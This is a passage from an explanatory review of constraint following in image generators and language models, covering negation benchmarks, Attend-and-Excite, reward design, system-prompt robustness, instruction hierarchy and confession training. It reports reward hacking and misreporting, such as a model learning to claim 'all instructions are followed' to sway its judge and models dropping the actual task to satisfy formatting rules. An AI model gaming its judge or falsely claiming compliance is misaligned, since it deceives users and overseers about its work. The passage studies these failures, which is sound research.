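Elfatairy and colleagues tested negated properties and relations but required every named object to appear, so a model couldn't satisfy "a non-red cup" by leaving out the cup. The table shows average results for prompts with a single condition.

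| Condition | Positive version satisfied | Negated version satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, such as "a red cup" or "a non-red cup" | 85.0% | 31.3% |
| Near or far | 45.8% | 43.2% |
| In front of or behind | 41.7% | 44.0% |

The colour result suggests that the models respond to the "red" in "non-red" and that "non" has only a small effect. A model that ignored the whole phrase would usually pass, because most cups it drew would be some other colour. A model that ignored only "non" would draw a red cup about 85% of the time and pass at most 15% of the time. The measured pass rate of 31.3% is much closer to the second case. The scoring program somewhat widens the gap between the pass rates for the positive and negated prompts, because it counts borderline colours as red for both.

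The near-equal results for depth are less encouraging than they look, because when the program couldn't determine which object was in front, it marked the positive version as failed and the negated version as passed. This accounts for more than half of the passes on negated depth prompts.

Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to recognise negation, but overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. An encoder that distinguishes "red" from "not red" helps little if the generator never learned to draw the difference. Even the small gain may have another cause, because the two versions of the model ran with different settings.

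Many image tools offer a separate box, called a negative prompt, for unwanted content. The software steers the image away from whatever the user enters there, so the model doesn't need to interpret words like "no". Neither benchmark tested this feature, and neither included the newest closed generators, such as Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2.5.

### Attend-and-Excite

Chefer and colleagues developed the first well-known repair for missing objects. Attend-and-Excite doesn't retrain the model. It adjusts the unfinished picture during drawing, so that each object in the prompt dominates at least one area. At each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, the software does the following:

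1. It runs the network once and averages its cross-attention into a 16-by-16 map for each token.
2. It discards the token that marks the start of the prompt, which absorbs much of the attention, and rescales the rest.
3. It smooths the map for each object, so that one stray patch with a high value can't pass for a whole animal.
4. It finds the highest value in each object's map and subtracts it from 1. The result is that object's loss.
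5. It takes the object with the largest loss and shifts the noisy grid slightly in the direction that would reduce that loss.
6. It runs the normal denoising step on the shifted grid.

If the highest values were 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "frog", the losses would be 0.3 and 0.8, and the software would adjust the grid in favour of the frog. At three of the early steps, it can repeat the adjustment until every object reaches a minimum value. The minimum rises from 0.05 at the first of these steps to 0.5 at the second and 0.8 at the third, because large, sudden changes tend to produce incoherent pictures. The software stops making adjustments halfway through the process because the later steps no longer move objects.

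In a survey, 65 people compared pictures from Attend-and-Excite, plain Stable Diffusion and two earlier fixes. They chose Attend-and-Excite 90.7% of the time for prompts with two animals and about 77% for prompts with objects and colours. Colours improved even though the method targets only objects, probably because the encoding of "cat" in a prompt for a blue cat already includes some information about "blue". The survey covered only 30 prompts, and respondents picked the pictures that matched best, so the results don't show how often both objects appeared. The method can't draw what the underlying model never learned, and Chefer and colleagues did not test it on negation.

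Chang and colleagues found that rewording a prompt could have a similar effect. Describing a neglected donut as "hollow-centered" made it appear in one picture, and replacing "bird" with "eagle" fixed another. The average gap in attention between the objects fell by about two-thirds for prompts that were fixed by adding descriptions, and grew slightly for those that still failed. This supports attention as a cause, but less directly than Attend-and-Excite does, because a new description changes the prompt's meaning as well as the attention. An automated version of the method produced correct pictures 10.1% to 16.3% more often than competing methods, including Attend-and-Excite.

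### Better captions, rewards and plans

Later fixes have mostly changed the training or the prompt. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023), Ramesh and colleagues at OpenAI suspected that generators ignored words because the captions they had learned from were vague or wrong. If a training picture shows a cup that its caption doesn't mention, the model learns that pictures needn't match their descriptions closely. The researchers trained a captioning model to write detailed descriptions of the training pictures, then trained several generators on the recaptioned pictures. These generators followed prompts more reliably, and OpenAI used the method to build DALL·E 3. But its results on ConceptMix show that better captions were not enough for dense prompts.

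Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, can target the conditions more directly. *Correlation-Weighted Multi-Reward Optimization for Compositional Generation* (2026) trained a generator on several rewards at once. The trained model's accuracy still fell steeply as concepts were added, from 84.1% of ConceptMix pictures with every concept right at two concepts to 18.8% at eight. It beat every other model in the study at each number of concepts, but its 18.8% can't safely be compared with DALL·E 3's 8%, because changing the judge alone raised DALL·E 3's score to 18%.

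A language model can instead plan the picture before the generator draws it. In LayoutGPT, for example, a language model decides where each object goes and passes the positions to the generator. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) notes that such methods need an input besides the prompt, and proposes building that structure into training instead.

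A simpler approach is to have a language model rewrite the prompt. Hu and colleagues tried this, using GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the prompts and GPT-Image-2.5 to generate the images. They also had GPT-6 Astra write a web page whose code draws the picture, instead of using an image generator. The table gives strict scores.

| Type of task | GPT-Image-2.5, original prompt | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompt | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
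|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Hidden calculation, such as the dice | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| All nine types | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Rewriting helped most with hidden calculations, presumably because the language model did the arithmetic and told the generator which faces the dice should show. On spatial tasks, the strict score fell and the partial-credit score stayed level, although Hu and colleagues describe the result as a very limited gain. Describing positions precisely helps little when the generator is bad at placing objects. The choice of rewriting model also mattered, since PromptEnhancer-32B, which was built for this purpose, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

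Code did better on quantity because a program can draw exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times. The resulting pictures were less attractive, so this approach suits a diagram better than a product photograph.

### Causes shared with language models

Conditions interfere with each other in both image generators and language models, as ConceptMix and Harada and colleagues' writing tests show. Low attention is also a plausible shared cause, since Attend-and-Excite and the steering methods for language models both improved results by raising the weight of neglected words.

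Reasoning before generating the image can help in both cases, but most image generators have no stage for this, so a language model has to do it instead.

Other causes are specific to pictures. An email can be made longer, but 60 kettles have to fit in one frame, and two objects can merge into one. A generator also can't recover a colour that its separate encoder attached to the wrong noun. When a generator draws from a single short prompt, it isn't affected by compaction or by the loss of early instructions that occurs in long conversations.

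Language models and image generators differ most in how they handle negation. Language models playing Taboo used the forbidden words much less when the prompt listed them, but naming an unwanted object or colour in an image prompt often puts it in the picture. The shop owner would do better to ask for a bare wooden table than for a table without cups, and to put "cups" in the negative prompt if the tool has one.

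## Training experiments

Developers can also change how a model handles constraints by training it further, and most of the experiments use one of three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better response in each pair. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and receives a score, called a reward, for each. A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

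### How a reward can permit dropping

The choice of reward matters. Suppose, for example, that a prompt has eight constraints and the reward is the share that a response satisfies. A response that meets all but the hardest constraint earns 7/8, or 0.875, and one that meets all eight earns 1, so this reward favours full compliance only slightly.

That small advantage can disappear if trying to meet the hardest constraint makes the model break others. Suppose an attempt succeeds 30% of the time and breaks one of the other constraints half the time. The average reward for trying is (6 + 0.5 + 0.3)/8, or 0.85, so the model would learn to skip the hardest constraint.

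An all-or-nothing reward gives 1 to a response that meets all eight constraints and 0 to any other. Skipping then gets no reward, while trying gets 0.15 on average (0.3 × 0.5, if the two outcomes are independent). But a weak model rarely gets any reward. If it meets each constraint 60% of the time, independently, it meets all eight in only 1.7% of responses. About three-quarters of groups of 16 responses would then contain no success, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses all score the same.

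This is less of a problem when prompts have few constraints. *VerIF* (2025) gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, and the share of prompts with at least one fully correct response was over 20% higher than with a single attempt. Reinforcement learning could make those occasional successes more common.

He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared such rewards directly in *AdvancedIF*. They trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with each one and tested it on 1,645 conversations with human-written prompts and criteria. The table shows the percentage of responses that met every criterion.

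| Reward used in training | Complex single messages | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half of each | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward did best on average, as the illustration would predict for a model that already succeeds about half the time. But the three scores in the table's last row average 52.8, not 55.7. The share reward's first two scores may also have been swapped in copying, since they would fit the rest of the table much better in the opposite order.

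The test also used the same all-or-nothing standard as the winning reward. The paper gives no per-constraint rates, so it is unclear whether the share reward taught the model to skip hard criteria. He and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that partial credit passes on more of the judge's mistakes.

An LLM judge decided whether each response met its criteria, and in early runs the model learned to get favorable judgments by adding phrases such as "all instructions are followed". The researchers then trained a better judge, whose agreement with people was 0.728, up from 0.515, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every prompt, one against self-praise and similar clutter and one against unfinished responses. The gains transferred only modestly to other tests. The model's score rose from 37.4 to 40.3 on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations,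 and stayed at about 90 on IFEval.

### Rewards from programs

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on IFEval's 25 types of constraint and 29 new ones. They used programs to check each constraint and rewarded a response for every one it met, so partial compliance earned partial credit. To test whether the training transferred to other kinds of constraint, they built IFBench from 58 types not used in training, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions.

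The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Test | Before | After constraint training | With an added reward for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, types seen in training | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench, types not seen in training | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2, general answer quality | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

Training produced large but uneven gains on unseen constraint types. Success on IFBench's rules about words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but only from 45.3% to 53.1% on its counting rules. Even within one constraint type, models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included those lower limits. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training on up to three, even though no test prompt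 had more than three.

However, the training also lowered the general quality of answers. In one example, a prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The trained model had learned to follow the formatting rules and drop the task itself, so it repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never addressed the question.

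Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this with a second model that scores general quality. A response that met the constraints gained an extra point if its quality score was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the quality but kept only about a quarter of the improvement on IFBench. They call the loss slight, which is true of IFEval but not of IFBench. This run lasted 1,100 training steps, while their runs typically lasted about 2,000, so shorter training may explain some of the difference.

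They also compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with DPO, using the same prompts and the same starting model. GRPO scored 89.7 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7, but on IFBench the scores were close, at 30.6 and 29.3. GRPO's advantage was therefore mostly on types of constraint that the model had seen in training.

### Rewards from checklists

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) extends such rewards to constraints that no program can check, such as an apology, by turning each request into a list of yes-or-no questions. A large Qwen model looked at responses of varying quality to each of 130,000 real requests and listed the ways a response could fail. It then scored pairs of new responses on every item, with help from a program when the item could be checked exactly. The researchers used the weighted average of these scores to pick the better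 response in each pair and trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

On FollowBench, a benchmark that adds constraints level by level, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. At the highest level, it rose from 54.4% to 61.8%. The IFEval score rose from 75.0% to 77.3%.

The best evidence that the checklist itself mattered is a comparison in which the same large model gave each response one overall score instead. Training on those scores lowered the IFEval score to 73.0%. It also lowered the score on InFoBench, another test of detailed instructions, from 78.1 to 76.1, whereas training with checklists raised it to 84.1. An overall score can miss obvious failures. In one case, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0.

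These gains are smaller than those from program-checked rewards, but general quality did not fall, and the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 33.5 to 36.2. Every checklist included an item requiring a direct, relevant answer, which the researchers added after early models learned to write summaries of a response instead of the response itself. The method depends on a capable starting model. When the researchers started with a version of Qwen that had no instruction training, ordinary supervised fine-tuning scored higher on FollowBench than the checklist method (55.8% against 51.7%).

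### Practice with many constraints

If models drop constraints because they rarely see prompts with many constraints in training, practice with such prompts should help. In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated 7,906 training prompts with up to eight constraints each and trained models using GRPO, with the number of constraints met as the reward. Llama 3.1 8B met every constraint on 36.2% of 1,200 test prompts from the same generator before training and on 88.1% after. On the hardest quarter of the test prompts, which had four to eight constraints each, the rate rose from 12% to 84%.

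Partial credit therefore doesn't necessarily teach a model to skip the hardest constraint. If it had here, the rate of meeting all constraints could not have risen so far. The constraints were probably easy and compatible enough for the model to learn them all.

The gains outside the generator's own prompts were much smaller. On IFEval, the all-constraints rate rose from 70.8% to 79.1% for Llama and from 86.1% to 87.1% for Qwen3 14B without reasoning. Part of Llama's improvement came from recurring rules about language and capital letters, such as capitalising every word, where its success rate rose from 44% to 99%. But the training also raised Llama's average score on a multi-turn test in eight languages from 68.6 to 78.4, although every training prompt was a single message.

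Ye and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the network's attention parameters, because training changed those most. That fits the experiments that steered attention, but the size of a change doesn't show how much it contributed to the gains. Resetting the attention parameters to their values from before training and testing the model again would be a better check.

Training produced much smaller gains in *RECAST* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), where many prompts have more than ten constraints. The researchers took existing pairs of prompts and responses, identified the constraints each response already satisfied, and added those to the prompt, so the added constraints could all be met together. Language models then wrote new responses to the 30,000 enlarged prompts, and other models voted for the best ones.

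The researchers fine-tuned two base models on these examples, then trained them further using GRPO, with the share of constraints met as the reward. The table shows how often each model met every constraint on the researchers' own test, both on average across its four difficulty levels and at the hardest level.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Hardest level | Qwen2.5 7B, average | Hardest level |
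|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own instruction training | 7.9% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| The examples that RECAST started from | 7.4% | 2.0% | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| RECAST examples | 9.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| RECAST examples, then reinforcement learning | 10.9% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline averages of about 32% are higher because they also include scores for only part of each prompt's constraints. At the hardest level, reinforcement learning added 2 to 2.5 points. Scores mostly differ by multiples of half a point, which implies about 200 prompts per level, so the gain is four or five responses. The gain also wasn't consistent, since Qwen's score fell from 6.5% to 4.5% at the third level.

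The training transferred to FollowBench, where reinforcement learning raised the all-constraints rate from 57.1% to 61.8% for Llama and from 59.6% to 63.2% for Qwen. Guo and colleagues did not try an all-or-nothing reward, which would have given these small models very few successes to learn from. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the larger models tested, scored only 13.5% at RECAST's hardest level.

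Developers now combine this kind of practice with training on long documents. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter agent on data that includes 13,000 prompts with constraints that a program checks and 10,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question requires the model to combine facts from the document with information the researchers inserted into the context. Answering these questions should help a model find and apply a rule in a long context, but choosing one correct answer is easier than following a rule throughout a long response.

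### Training on system prompts

Standing rules need different training examples, because the model has to keep following the rules when a later message conflicts with them. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took 1,850 system prompts for training data from two public libraries of custom assistants. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly five user messages that conflicted with the rules and five that did not, and GPT-4o wrote the example responses.

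For DPO, the researchers paired about 10,000 of GPT-4o's responses with poor ones from a weaker model. They also used 10,000 pairs in which the worse response was written under looser constraints, so the training directly discouraged dropping constraints.

The table shows the pass rates for Llama 3 8B after each stage, with two OpenAI models for comparison. In the second test, the conversation included 5 to 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, meant to draw the model away from its system prompt.

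| Model | Realistic rules | Rules with distracting examples | Rules under attack | IFEval constraints in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, generic examples | 38.9% | 21.2% | 62.9% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, realistic examples | 46.0% | 24.6% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, realistic examples and DPO | 64.9% | 66.7% | 72.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% | 91.7% | 78.1% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% | 93.5% | 93.8% |

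DPO helped most with distracting examples, which suggests that training can weaken a model's tendency to copy the pattern of earlier replies. The test prompts came from the same libraries as the training prompts, although the researchers kept 14 of them out of training. GPT-4o also judged most of these responses, which may favour a model trained to imitate it. The gain on IFEval constraints is more convincing because it doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

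The improvement did not extend reliably to the test in which users attack the rules. DPO did not change Llama 3 8B's score on that test, and it lowered OLMo 2 7B's from 76.9% to 69.5%. Training also may not remove the limit on how many rules a model can handle. When Mu and colleagues added up to 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of a text adventure game, the pass rates of five models without this training, including o3-mini, fell towards zero.

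### Ranking operators above users

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to rank instructions by their source, a ranking they called an instruction hierarchy. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the models to follow a user's instructions when they were compatible with the system prompt and ignore them when they were not. Mu and colleagues note that Wallace's team published little about its data or models, which makes the method hard to reproduce.

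In March 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues released a public training set for the same purpose with their paper *IH-Challenge*. They identify three reasons such training is difficult. First, a model may break a system prompt's rule because it sided with the user or because it couldn't follow the rule. If the kettle shop's assistant exceeds a word limit after a customer asks for a detailed reply, for example, it may just have miscounted. Second, conflicts between instructions can be subtle. Third, a model can learn to refuse too many requests, since a refusal rarely breaks a rule.

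To address these difficulties, IH-Challenge uses tasks that programs can check and generates new attacks as the model improves during training. GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of the benchmarks differed from the training tasks and some used human attackers, so the gain was not limited to familiar prompts. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, while helpfulness on general safety tests improved, so the model had not learned to refuse everything. These results concern conflicts between instructions and don't measure how often the model drops a system prompt's rule when no other instruction conflicts with it.

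*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) creates training data without a judge. It pairs two text-processing instructions and carries out each one with a Python program. The programs' outputs become the preferred and rejected responses. The paper then tests whether the training generalizes, including to parts of IHEval. The program-generated examples are exact and easy to produce, but they cover a narrower range of conflicts than the realistic system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected.

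### Whether training for reasoning makes models less obedient

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) tested models on maths problems with added constraints, using a benchmark called MathIF. Training that improved reasoning often made models worse at following the constraints, and so did longer reasoning. One plausible cause is that such training usually rewards the correct final answer, so ignoring a rule about how to present it doesn't reduce the reward.

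Results from other studies are mixed. In MulDimIF's tests, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning met all constraints in 32.7% of cases, compared with 36.2% for Meta's own version. But at 70 billion parameters, the model trained this way scored higher than Meta's, 60.3% to 56.8%. Constraint training also reversed the small model's loss, raising its score to 82.1%.

Turning reasoning on in a model that already supports it usually helps. In MulDimIF, it raised Qwen3 32B's score from 58.9% to 66.5%. In AdvancedIF, more reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.9% to 68.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet from 58.2% to 63.8%, but it made almost no difference to the newer Gemini 3 Pro (74.5% and 74.7%). In 2026, COMPLEXIF found larger benefits on harder formatting constraints.

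Constraint training can remove the advantage of reasoning. In MulDimIF, Qwen3 8B scored 61.0% with reasoning and 56.2% without it before training, but 83.7% with reasoning and 86.9% without it afterwards. Once a model has learned to handle a set of constraints directly, reasoning through them first may help little.

Reasoning may help more with unfamiliar constraints than with familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 8B to follow constraints using reasoning. It scored 54.1 on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, compared with 44.6 for the trained Tülu model. On IFEval, which tests familiar types, it scored 88.2, compared with 92.2 for the Tülu model. The two models also differed in their earlier training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

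MathIF's warning therefore seems to apply to training that rewards only correct answers. It doesn't show that reasoning itself makes models drop constraints.

### Training models to report what they missed

None of the rewards for following constraints gives a model credit for admitting that it missed one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a kettle email that leaves out the request for a photo scores zero whether or not the model adds a note disclosing the omission. AdvancedIF's early runs show that a model can even learn to claim full compliance because the claim sways the judge.

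OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method for training models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to Quartz, the model writes this report after its normal answer. The report lists every explicit and implicit instruction and states whether the model followed each one. A separate reward model scores only the report, for honesty and completeness. A good report on the kettle email would mark four conditions as met and the photo request as not met.

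On its alignment blog, OpenAI argues that a model's honest reports of its own faults, or confessions, should be easier to reward than perfect answers, because a judge can check one admitted fault more easily than it can find every fault in a response. The experiments included ordinary constraints, such as keeping each sentence to a set number of words. In that experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weaker judge to score both the answers and the confessions.

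OpenAI found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction when they had done so out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. Confessions should therefore work better for overrides than for miscounts or overlooked clauses. If the model wrongly believes that the email includes a request for a photo, an honest report will repeat the mistake.

Training a model to obey a rule doesn't teach it to report the rule. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to avoid five banned ingredients, using examples covering 900 dishes. After supervised fine-tuning, the model complied 90% of the time but, when asked, could name an average of only 0.16 of the five ingredients. Adding 20 examples of correct self-description left that average unchanged and reduced compliance to 78%. Reinforcement learning also weakened the model's ability to report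 its constraints. A confession should be easier when the instructions are still in the context, as in the kettle email, because the model can reread them first.
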